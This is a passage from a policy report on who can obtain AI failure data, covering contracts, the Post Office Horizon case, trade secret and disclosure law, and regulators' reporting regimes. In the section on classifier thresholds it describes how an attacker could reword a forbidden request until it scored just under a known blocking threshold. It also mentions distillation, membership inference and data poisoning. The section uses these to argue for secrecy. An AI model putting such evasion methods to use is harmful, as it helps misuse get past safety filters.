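A binding rule can help a city in the same way. In one of the seven cities Johnson and colleagues studied, official policy required an AI review before purchase. When a vendor told the city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she refused to buy the product. Reviewers in some other cities had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

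A buyer's size also affects what it can obtain. The largest US banks helped Anthropic design its customer-held storage, although DORA doesn't govern their American business. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns public buyers that unrealistic demands for transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and a large bank can sustain a long negotiation more easily than a small city can.

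| | EU model clauses | GovAI Coalition texts | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary template | Voluntary templates | Binding on financial firms |
| Performance data | Test reports and accuracy levels; logs at the end of the contract, or in real time as an option | Vendor's answers before purchase; a means to monitor performance | Performance targets and continuing monitoring, for critical or important functions |
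| Audit | Once a year or after a substantial modification | A means to audit performance | Unrestricted, for the firm and its regulator, for critical or important functions |
| Incidents | Vendor corrects breaches of the clauses and informs the buyer | Response plan and remedies | Help free or at a price set in advance |
| Publication | Buyer may publish audit conclusions | Vendor's answers may become public | No right to publish |

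### The Post Office Horizon case

A buyer also has to use the rights it obtains. Fujitsu built and ran Horizon, the accounting system that Britain's Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many branches, generally had to make good any shortfall in their accounts. Bugs in Horizon could create a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office itself prosecuted many sub-postmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting, relying on Horizon's figures.

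Fujitsu held the detailed transaction records, and its contract was with the Post Office, not with the sub-postmasters. Fujitsu (2024) told the public inquiry in its closing submissions that, from the end of 2002, the contract allowed the Post Office to send an Audit Record Query (ARQ), and Fujitsu would extract the transactions from its audit trail. The Post Office could also ask Fujitsu to analyse fault logs and provide witness statements, up to a maximum number of queries a year.

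Under the contract, the Post Office paid an annual charge for the wider security service, with no separate fee for each query. The charge could rise if the Post Office wanted a higher maximum number of queries, so it had a reason to ration them as it approached the limit. A former Fujitsu employee likewise described a charging mechanism tied to the volume of queries to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024).

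Several Post Office witnesses blamed the contract's limits for how they had conducted investigations. Fujitsu replied that the Post Office had agreed to those limits and could have renegotiated them. Fujitsu had an obvious interest in shifting blame, but the case files support part of its argument. In eight of the cases the inquiry examined, the Post Office apparently obtained no ARQ data, and in seven of those there was no sign that it had contacted Fujitsu. Some of its investigators didn't know they could request the data. In 2013 a Post Office employee worried that colleagues might not know "what extra reports to ask for" and so might not give "a true picture".

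Fujitsu's support staff also kept a list of faults, the Known Error Log, which sub-postmasters couldn't see. When more than 500 of them sued, the Post Office at first resisted disclosing the log. It became important evidence in the High Court's December 2019 judgment, which found that Horizon's bugs could cause shortfalls. Fujitsu told the inquiry that it had informed the Post Office about bugs it identified. It named more than thirty people involved in investigations and prosecutions who, it argued, had known at the time that such faults existed.

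The Post Office nevertheless often expected sub-postmasters to identify the fault. In 2012 a lawyer acting for it proposed serving only a general statement about Horizon, which would "place the onus on the defence to specify what if anything is wrong". Sub-postmasters without access to the error log or the audit data had little chance of doing that. When Post Office staff proposed a full investigation of Horizon in 2010, with outside verification, the head of criminal law objected strongly. He recognised that well-founded doubts about the system would threaten the Post Office's ability to prosecute. This gave the Post Office a reason not to look for evidence that it had a contractual right to obtain.

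In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to obtain and disclose relevant evidence. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, dealt mainly with the harm and with compensation. According to that volume, about 1,000 people were convicted on the basis of Horizon data, and sub-postmasters suffered imprisonment, bankruptcy and illness. It also found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. According to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*, the final report was still to come and was expected to make Fujitsu's share of the blame clearer.

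The Post Office eventually obtained broader rights. From January 2014 the contract required Fujitsu to supply event logs, helpdesk records and technical reports for court cases, and Fujitsu could charge reasonable extra costs. Most of the prosecutions were over by then, and only the Post Office held the new rights. An optional article in the EU's model clauses would let a public body obtain the technical information behind an AI system's output and pass it to the person affected, who could then check how the system produced that output. The public body decides whether to include the article when it signs the contract, before anyone has a decision to challenge.

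## When failure data counts as a trade secret

The vendor that told an American city its performance information was "proprietary" used a word with no fixed legal meaning, whereas "trade secret" has a legal definition. If failure data meets that definition, a vendor can try to keep it from competitors, journalists and the public even when no contract clause supports withholding it. The strength of a trade secret claim depends on the record, and the claim is usually much weaker against a regulator than against the public.

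### The test in American and EU law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main federal statute, covers almost any business or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering and independent discovery, so trade secret law, unlike patent law, doesn't stop a rival from using information it worked out on its own. Most states have similar laws based on a model text, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act.

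The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, protects information that meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The directive gives rights to this lawful controller, while the American statute gives them to the owner, meaning someone with rightful title or a licence. A cloud host that stores a log without owning its contents might therefore find it easier to make a claim in the EU.

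Reasonable measures to protect a secret include passwords, lists of who may open a file, and confidentiality clauses. A vendor may lose trade secret protection for its failure rate if it emails the figure to a customer with no duty of confidentiality. Anthropic described the causes of Claude Code faults in a public post, so it could hardly claim those causes as trade secrets.

Both laws mainly forbid people to obtain a secret improperly, or to use or reveal it in breach of a duty. Neither gives a company a general right to refuse a lawful demand. The American statute doesn't restrict the lawful activities of government bodies. It also protects an individual who passes a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But a wrong answer about water damage may not break any law, so an insurer's employee who reported one couldn't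 count on that protection. The EU directive leaves in force any law that requires companies to disclose information in the public interest, whether to the authorities or to everyone. It also shields people who reveal wrongdoing in order to protect the general public interest.

### Four records of one failure

Suppose the update in the invented example raised bad answers across the fifty insurers from 100 to 150 a month, out of 2 million requests. A journalist asks the vendor for its monthly failure rate and incident report, the content log, and its safety classifier settings.

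The vendor has a weak claim that the failure rate is a trade secret. It may well have kept the number secret, and a rival could quote it in a sales pitch, which arguably gives it economic value. But the rival would learn nothing about how to build a better model. The vendor would lose business mainly because customers learned that its product was worse than they had thought. Each insurer can also lawfully count the failures it sees, although it can't work out the total for all fifty. The claim gets stronger as the vendor adds detail. If a table showed that failures fell by a third after the vendor began checking each answer with a second, smaller model, rivals would learn which technique was worth copying.

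An incident report usually mixes information that deserves protection with information that doesn't. For example, one might read: "From March 3 to March 20, the assistant wrongly told claims staff that 61 policies covered water damage. The errors began after engineers cut the policy extract from twenty pages to eight. They fixed the problem by moving exclusions to the top." The first sentence describes harm, and the insurers concerned already know part of it. The other two describe design choices that a rival could use. Storing the first sentence in the same file as the others doesn't make it a trade secret.

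Most of the secrets in the content log belong to the insurers. OpenAI's standard agreement, for example, treats prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information. The vendor can cite its duty to the insurers when it refuses the journalist, and it may also cite privacy, but it can't claim a policyholder's letter as its own trade secret. Its own claim is to the collection as a whole, because two million exchanges could help a rival train a competing model. A single wrong answer would help very little. The vendor also has almost no trade-secret argument against an insurer that asks for its own exchanges, since that information is the insurer's.

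The vendor's claim to its classifier settings is the strongest of the four. Suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for likely misuse, and the vendor blocks anything above a threshold of 0.8. An attacker who knew the threshold and had a good imitation of the classifier could privately reword a forbidden request until it scored 0.79, then send it once. Without them, the attacker would have to experiment on the live system, where a run of blocked requests might attract attention. A rival could also save the money the vendor spent finding a threshold that blocks most misuse without annoying customers. The threshold reveals much less on its own, because 0.8 may mean something quite different on another classifier's scale. The vendor could keep the threshold secret and still publish how often it blocks harmless requests.

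### The case for secrecy and the replies to it

AI companies depend on trade secrets more than many other businesses. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, which may include new algorithms. Much of AI's progress comes from better data selection, more computing power and accumulated know-how, and often only trade-secret law protects these. That protection ends once the information becomes public, and a court can't restore it.

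Records of failures can reveal how a system works. With enough inputs and outputs, a rival can use distillation to train a cheaper model that imitates the original. Musser also describes membership inference, in which someone uses carefully chosen inputs to find out whether particular material was in the training data. Both methods require exchanges with the model. Neither works with only an error count, such as 150 wrong answers in 2 million, so this argument justifies keeping the log of exchanges secret much more than the error count.

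Rivals can also learn from failure data what not to try. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act recognises this kind of negative knowledge, such as long and expensive research proving that a process won't work. If the vendor spent six months learning that short policy extracts cause missed exclusions, a rival that read the incident report could skip that work. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) makes the related argument about training data that companies have less incentive to develop new methods if they must hand them to competitors.

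But the rival's saving also benefits its customers, who would otherwise have received the same wrong answers. When a fault can cause serious harm, it is hard to justify letting every company discover it separately, as American hospitals had to with defects in their health-record software. A legislature could require the vendor to publish the warning ("short extracts cause missed exclusions") but let it keep the details of the repair secret. The vendor would lose part of its lead, but rivals would still have to find their own fix.

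Attackers can exploit a published fault until the vendor fixes it, so a short delay before publication makes sense, as it does for customers' own reports. Musser adds that even general information about how a company collects data can help attackers, who may plant a few manipulated examples online, hoping the company will train on them. Neither risk justifies withholding the report from a regulator that has secure systems and could warn other vendors at once. But the regulator would be another target for hackers, which is a reason to send it a description and a few examples instead of the complete log.

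Vendors also warn that forced disclosure discourages record-keeping. Employees who expect their incident reports to be made public may write vague ones, or handle incidents by phone to avoid a written record. This is plausible, because a vendor largely controls what it investigates and writes down. Filing reports confidentially with a regulator removes the fear of publicity but not of fines or lawsuits, so the regulator also needs the power to require particular records and to punish companies that don't keep them.

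An Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report on their prices. They may mark information as a trade secret, but the state can still publish it if the public interest requires. According to the 2025 appeals-court decision reproduced in a Supreme Court petition from PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, companies had filed thousands of claimed secrets and the state had never published one. The state's lawyer accepted that the pending lawsuit might have been part of the reason. Companies evidently do file under such a law, since they have no choice, but the public may still learn little.

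Buyers need performance data to choose a product. If they can't compare failure rates, a vendor that spends money to reduce errors may be unable to charge more than a vendor that doesn't. The appeals court accepted that a state has a substantial interest in correcting this kind of imbalance between sellers and buyers. In a brief supporting California's training data law, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compares the required disclosures to an ingredient label. A failure rate would arguably be more useful to an insurer than such a label, because it describes how well the product works, and it would reveal less about how the vendor made it.

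### When a government publishes what a company filed

American companies that object to disclosure laws often rely on the Constitution. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets.

Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling them, which meant submitting data on their health, safety and environmental effects. It sued over the agency's power to use and disclose that data. The Court held that the data was property if state law recognised it as a trade secret. Whether disclosure could be a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data, and Congress had changed the rules twice.

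Before October 1972, the pesticide statute didn't address disclosure. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy and worked in an industry of great public concern, so it couldn't reasonably expect the EPA to keep its data confidential. From 1972 to 1978, the statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing it. If the agency broke that promise, it could owe compensation. From October 1978, the statute allowed the agency to disclose health, safety and environmental data. A company that knew this and still submitted data in exchange for permission to sell its pesticide could hardly call the disclosure a taking.

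U.S. Supreme Court Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest period. In a separate opinion, she pointed out that the industry was as heavily regulated after 1972 as before. If regulation alone defeated an expectation of secrecy, it should have done so in both periods. Her objection matters for AI because California has argued that AI companies should expect more scrutiny even though their industry is new.

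The lesson of *Monsanto* for a failure-reporting law is to state from the start what the regulator may publish. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the decision to Oregon's drug-price law. It refused to find that every publication under the law would be a taking, because companies knew the conditions when they filed. According to the ruling, as it appears in PhRMA's petition, expectations of secrecy may be "particularly diminished" for health and safety information about a drug. A company could still challenge a particular disclosure.

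A pesticide maker got a registration in return for its data, but an AI vendor could reply that it receives no comparable benefit, because it needs no registration to sell an insurer a claims assistant. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2015, when it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that justified taking part of a farmer's crop. The Ninth Circuit found the drug market more like the pesticide market than the raisin market. The AI market falls somewhere between those two, and a court would probably accept the exchange of data for permission to sell more readily for a medical model than for a general chatbot.

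The Ninth Circuit's ruling may not be final. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the case (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). The Court often does this before deciding whether to hear an appeal.

Another appeals court, the First Circuit, had earlier reached a different result in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), when it struck down a Massachusetts law requiring disclosure of tobacco ingredients. Musser says it is the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation, and notes that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. The decision is less of a threat to laws that require disclosure of failure rates, because a count of the people a cigarette harmed can't help a rival copy it the way an ingredient list can.

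Musser suggests that legislators could reduce the risk further by adding a compensation procedure. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system in which companies first went to arbitration over the value of their data. Such a procedure would make a court less likely to strike down the whole law, although the government might have to pay for some disclosures.

### Public-records requests

Once a vendor files failure data with a US agency, anyone can ask for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades, if a company had been required to file the information, many courts let the agency withhold it only if disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm.

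The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would still have required that disclosure cause genuine harm.

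The decision still governs the exemption, and it makes failure data easier to withhold. The vendor in the invented example no longer has to show that its monthly failure rate would help a rival. It may be enough that the vendor keeps such figures private and that the agency promised to do the same. But Congress amended the act in 2016 to require that an agency also foresee harm from disclosure before it withholds a record. A federal appeals court in New York held in 2022 that harm to the company's commercial or financial interests counts for this exemption. A vendor could argue that lost sales qualify.

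A promise of secrecy therefore strengthens the vendor's claim for compensation under *Monsanto* and helps the agency refuse requests for the vendor's data under *Argus Leader*. An agency that wants frank reports could promise to protect only root causes and security details, and reserve the right to publish totals, rather than promise complete confidentiality. It also has more freedom with figures it produces itself, because the exemption covers only information obtained from an outside party. The exemption would not normally apply, for example, to a failure rate that the flood agency calculated from its own employees' corrections.

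States have their own public-records laws. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles in January 2022 after someone requested its permit application and its correspondence with the department. Waymo had redacted parts of these documents, the requester objected, and the department told the company it would need a court order to keep the redacted parts secret. These covered how the cars handled certain road conditions, when they needed human help, and how Waymo dealt with collisions. Waymo argued that disclosure would help competitors and discourage companies from investing in the technology in California.

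In February 2022 a judge in Sacramento granted a preliminary injunction that kept the redacted material secret. The department had not defended the requester's position. The decision binds no other court because it came from a trial court, and it is little guide to how a contested case would end because the argument was one-sided. The case shows a practical weakness of public-records requests. The department already had the information and could use it to regulate Waymo, so it had little reason to spend money helping an outsider obtain it.

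### Decisions based on a secret score

Houston's school district used EVAAS, a statistical system made by the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. The district acknowledged that errors could occur, but told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change other teachers' scores.

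The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge allowed one of its claims to go to trial. The Constitution requires a fair procedure before a public employer takes away a protected job, and the judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired. He rejected the union's other main constitutional claims and didn't order SAS to reveal its methods. The proper remedy, he wrote, was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact." The district settled that October. It agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers couldn't verify them, and paid the union's legal fees of $237,000.

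The ruling gives a public body a reason to demand records before it buys a system, because it may be unable to defend its decisions without them. A private insurer's policyholder couldn't use the same argument, since the constitutional right to a fair procedure applies only against the government. The right to challenge a single score also doesn't give anyone access to the system's overall failure rate.

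### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. The law doesn't require developers to disclose failure data, but a lawsuit challenging it may influence later laws that do.

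Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's AI training data law on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The next day, it published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI hadn't shown that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

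If other courts follow this approach, an AI vendor would have to explain what is secret and valuable about a particular failure record, rather than simply claim that all performance data is proprietary. The judge ruled only on a request for temporary relief, though, and xAI can still offer more specific evidence. In November 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision. The court hadn't published a ruling by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

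The First Amendment argument came closer to success. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on it, although he thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, which has less protection. The argument could also apply to failure data, and a company wouldn't have to show that the data is a trade secret. In its brief in the Oregon case, xAI lists what "internal analysis shows about a product's efficacy and its flaws" among the things companies may prefer not to reveal.

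A law would be safer from this objection if it required vendors to file failure data with an agency, which then published it. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit noted that courts have repeatedly treated publication by the state as a narrower measure than forcing a company to address the public. The agency could also put every vendor's figures in the same format, making them easier to compare.

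### Releasing part of a record

A regulator often needs more detail than the public. It may have to inspect the faulty exchanges and the classifier settings to judge whether a repair will work, while an insurer choosing a product mainly needs to know how often it fails and at which tasks. The table shows one reasonable way to divide access to the four records in the invented example.

| Record | For a regulator, in confidence | For the public |
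|---|---|---|
| Monthly failure rate | Broken down by task, model version and configuration | Total and main tasks, with the number of requests |
| Incident report | Complete, including the cause and the repair | What happened, how many people it affected and whether the fault remains |
| Content log | Relevant exchanges, with personal details removed where possible | A few artificial examples that show the same fault |
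| Classifier thresholds | Settings and test results | Rates of missed misuse and wrongly blocked requests |

This division works only if the regulator uses the data it receives. The Post Office had a contractual right to Horizon's records but strong incentives not to look at them. A regulator may also lack staff or not want to admit that it missed a problem, so the published figures should be detailed enough for outsiders to notice problems themselves.

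The EU's Court of Justice has given regulators and judges a similar role as intermediaries. A mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. A company that considers part of such an explanation a trade secret must show that part to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

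Redaction removes sensitive passages and leaves the rest of a document readable. But the company decides first what to redact, and it has an incentive to redact too much, as some carmakers did when they blacked out the narratives in their crash reports. A regulator can discourage this by requiring a reason for each redaction and a short public summary of what the passage concerns. In the incident report above, the vendor could redact "from twenty pages to eight" and leave the statement that a change to the policy extract caused the errors.

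Aggregation hides individual cases in a total, but it can still expose a customer if the groups overlap. If one report gives 150 failures for all fifty insurers and another gives 147 for the forty-nine in a trade association, anyone can work out that the remaining insurer had 3. Broad ranges prevent this but may hide the fault. The update raised the failure rate from 5 to 7.5 per 100,000 requests, and a vendor that reported only "between 2 and 10" would publish the same range before and after. An industry-wide average would protect each vendor's figures even better, but it wouldn't help a buyer choose between vendors.

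Protective orders let people use a secret in a lawsuit without making it public. An American judge may allow only outside lawyers and experts to read certain files, and can punish anyone who leaks them. Under the EU directive, courts can restrict access, but at least one person from each side and its lawyers must be able to see the evidence. The news organisations suing OpenAI received their 20 million conversations under a protective order. Such orders work well for resolving the dispute between the parties, but they do much less for an insurer outside the lawsuit, which may have the same fault in its own system and no right to read the evidence.

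A vendor keeps more control over its logs if outsiders can inspect them but not copy them. In software lawsuits, experts often read source code on a computer with no internet connection, take notes and print only a limited number of pages. A vendor could let a regulator's statistician or an independent auditor examine its logs in the same way and leave with only counts, not the conversations themselves. The inspector would need to be able to search the records, because a random sample, like a short pilot, would usually miss failures this rare. Starting with the complaints and the insurers' corrected claims and matching them to the log would work better. The vendor would also have to preserve the files and a record of each search, so that someone else could repeat the work if the vendor disputed the result.

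## How medicine, road and aviation regulators obtain failure data

A vendor that can keep its failure data from customers and journalists may still have to give it to a regulator. American laws on medical devices, drugs, cars and aircraft require companies to report certain failures regardless of their contracts. These laws differ in what triggers a report, how soon it is due and how much the public sees.

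### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports from device manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public.

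Within ten working days, hospitals must report deaths linked to a medical device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. A manufacturer therefore learns of serious harm at every hospital that obeys the law, even if its sales contracts don't cover failure data. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

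FDA staff and manufacturers monitor the reports, and anyone can search most of them in the public MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, an entry contains the device, its maker, the dates, the type of event, a short description and the manufacturer's comments on its findings. The FDA removes patients' names and trade secrets. Until 2019 the agency also let some manufacturers report familiar problems in summaries that never appeared in MAUDE. It ended that programme after journalists exposed it, and released records of more than five million incidents.

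#### What the reports reveal about AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this system works for AI. It covered 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared and the 943 reports linked to them between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports. One identifies microbes in patients' samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. These products aren't necessarily worse than the others, because their makers may be more careful about reporting.

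None of the reports gave the location of the event, and many lacked other basic facts. The date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Manufacturers couldn't always get the missing information. The maker of the glucose meter noted in one report that the user had "refused to troubleshoot" with its staff.

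The categories were also unreliable. Manufacturers classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions and two as deaths, but the text of both death reports indicated that the device hadn't caused the death. Another report recorded an injury after a heart scan analysis wrongly came back negative, but the company later found that a human analyst had made the mistake. The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. A hospital monitoring system had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts, which could kill someone if it happened again.

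Babic and colleagues' most important objection is that the system collects single events, while many AI faults are visible only across a group of cases. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The device may have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly miscalibrated, even though no single doctor would have had anything to report. A correct device would average 80 cases, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so 30 cases is 12.5 standard deviations too few.

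Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also file an update for any quarter in which they significantly change a device's training data or the conditions in which customers use it. The updates would include checks on whether similar patients get similar results. This would help regulators find faults that have no single victim, though it relies on the manufacturer to notice that its device is now used on different patients.

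Researchers studying AI failures in MAUDE first have to find the relevant reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a study of reports up to August 2024, searched by manufacturer and device name, then sorted the reports into 27 broad types of problem. Only one type specifically covers software, including AI, and it could include both a wrong diagnosis and a frozen screen.

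The FDA has begun to look beyond incident reports. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect gradual decline. It described this as an early request for ideas, and it imposed no new duties on manufacturers. In January 2026 it began taking applications for a pilot called TEMPO, which lets makers of some digital health devices offer them without first meeting certain requirements if they collect and report data on real-world performance. A regulator can offer earlier market access in return for data only if companies need its permission to sell, and they don't need the FDA's permission to sell a claims assistant to an insurer.

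### Drugs

Drug companies also have to report harm, and the way they comply is the closest existing model for an AI supply chain. Suppose an American company develops a drug and licenses it to a German company to sell in Europe. A doctor in Munich tells the German company that a patient has had a serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention. The American company must report such reactions to the FDA within 15 days of learning of them, even if they happened abroad. The German company must also report to European authorities. Each company therefore needs to know about the reactions reported to the other.

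They solve this with a safety data exchange agreement, a contract that accompanies the licence. It typically specifies which cases each company must pass on, in what format and within how many days. The German company might have to send serious cases within five days, so that the American company has time to assess them. The agreement also specifies which company keeps the main safety database and who answers regulators' questions. The companies regularly compare their lists of cases to find any that one sent and the other never received. Under European guidance, companies should have such agreements.

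The reporting duty gives both companies a reason to insist on a contract that requires sharing, because a partner that withholds a case exposes the other to penalties. Without the duty, the German company might prefer to keep complaints to itself, much as an integrator might hide its product's failures from customers.

The FDA's reviewers look for patterns in the reports and can change a drug's label or seek the drug's withdrawal. The public can search the reports, without patients' names, in a database that the FDA has updated daily since August 2025. But doctors and patients mostly report voluntarily, and most reactions go unreported. A report also doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction, and the database doesn't record how many people took the drug without a reaction. A regulator can still combine ten years of reports on a drug because the drug itself rarely changes.

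OpenAI's terms, by contrast, let the company use any feedback it receives but don't require customers to send any. If both the developer and the insurer had to report serious wrong answers, each would probably want a clause specifying who must send what and by when.

### Early warnings after the Firestone failures

In July 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, of 21 claims involving failed Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. The agency didn't open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on crashes involving the tyres. Ford had meanwhile replaced Firestone tyres for customers in several other countries without having to tell NHTSA. Investigators eventually linked the tyres to more than 200 deaths in the United States.

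Congress responded in November 2000 with a law requiring manufacturers to send NHTSA the kind of information that State Farm had noticed. Within 60 days of the end of each quarter, large vehicle makers must report claims and notices of deaths and injuries, along with totals for property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports (accounts of problems from dealers and the company's own staff). They sort these by model and by component, such as brakes or steering. They also report how many vehicles they made, so NHTSA can calculate a rate.

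NHTSA at first decided to keep much of this data secret. *Tire Safety Data Should Be Public, Judge Says* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006) reports that Judge Richard Leon told the agency to reconsider its view that releasing tyre data would cause "competitive harm". Under the rule it adopted the following year, NHTSA publishes death, injury and property damage claims but keeps consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports confidential. Customers complain about a steering fault before it kills anyone, so the confidential records usually give the earliest sign of a defect, and the public mostly sees later signs.

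The system also depends on manufacturers reporting honestly. Honda failed to report 1,729 death and injury claims between 2003 and 2014. In 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million for this and for related failures to report warranty claims.

A defect may be missing from a regulator's data if nobody has made a claim about it. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the file it opened in October, records no early-warning claims and no field reports. The evidence was the petition and three links to video footage. Passengers and bystanders can film a speeding car, but few people would see an insurer's wrong answer to a policyholder.

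### Crashes of automated vehicles

Quarterly totals were too slow and too general for software that drives. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered named companies to report individual crashes. The order covers "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises, and automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for.

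NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the rules since June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed. Makers of those systems must report many of the less serious crashes by the middle of the next month. A company that doesn't report fully, truthfully and on time can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

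The order requires a company to report a crash because the system was in use, whether or not it was at fault, so the company can't wait until it has established the cause. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice of a crash, even if the company hasn't verified it. Applied to AI, the same rule would require a vendor to report a credible complaint about a serious wrong answer before its engineers had reproduced the fault.

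The 2025 amendment relaxed other parts of the order, replacing a one-day deadline for reporting the worst crashes with the five-day one and dropping the requirement to report minor property damage in some cases. According to NHTSA, the earlier version had also covered driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle was towed away.

#### Counts without a denominator

Espeland (2026), an analyst at NHTSA, counted 1,493 separate crashes involving highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. In its notice about extending the order, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, and about 3,704 reports on driver assistance.

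Tesla has filed roughly 85% of the driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes since reporting began, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Lambert believes that Tesla owners drive more miles with these systems than other companies' customers do, so the higher share doesn't establish that Tesla's cars are more dangerous. Manufacturers also differ in how they learn of crashes. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, some receive crash data from their cars almost at once, while others may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. A company with better telemetry can therefore look worse because it learns of more of its crashes.

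Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that this makes crash rates hard to compare, although Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Several organisations asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect more data. The agency declined to add mileage or near misses because of the extra work for companies, and because it uses its crash-reporting order to find defects rather than to rank manufacturers. It can still ask for mileage when it investigates. Consumer Reports supported a three-year extension of the order in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, and NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

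#### The redacted narratives

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. A company can request confidentiality for only three parts of the form: the software version, whether the car was within its "operational design domain" (the conditions the system was designed for), and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA expressly gave companies no assurance that it would keep the rest secret. After the *Argus Leader* decision, such an assurance would help companies argue that the information should stay secret.

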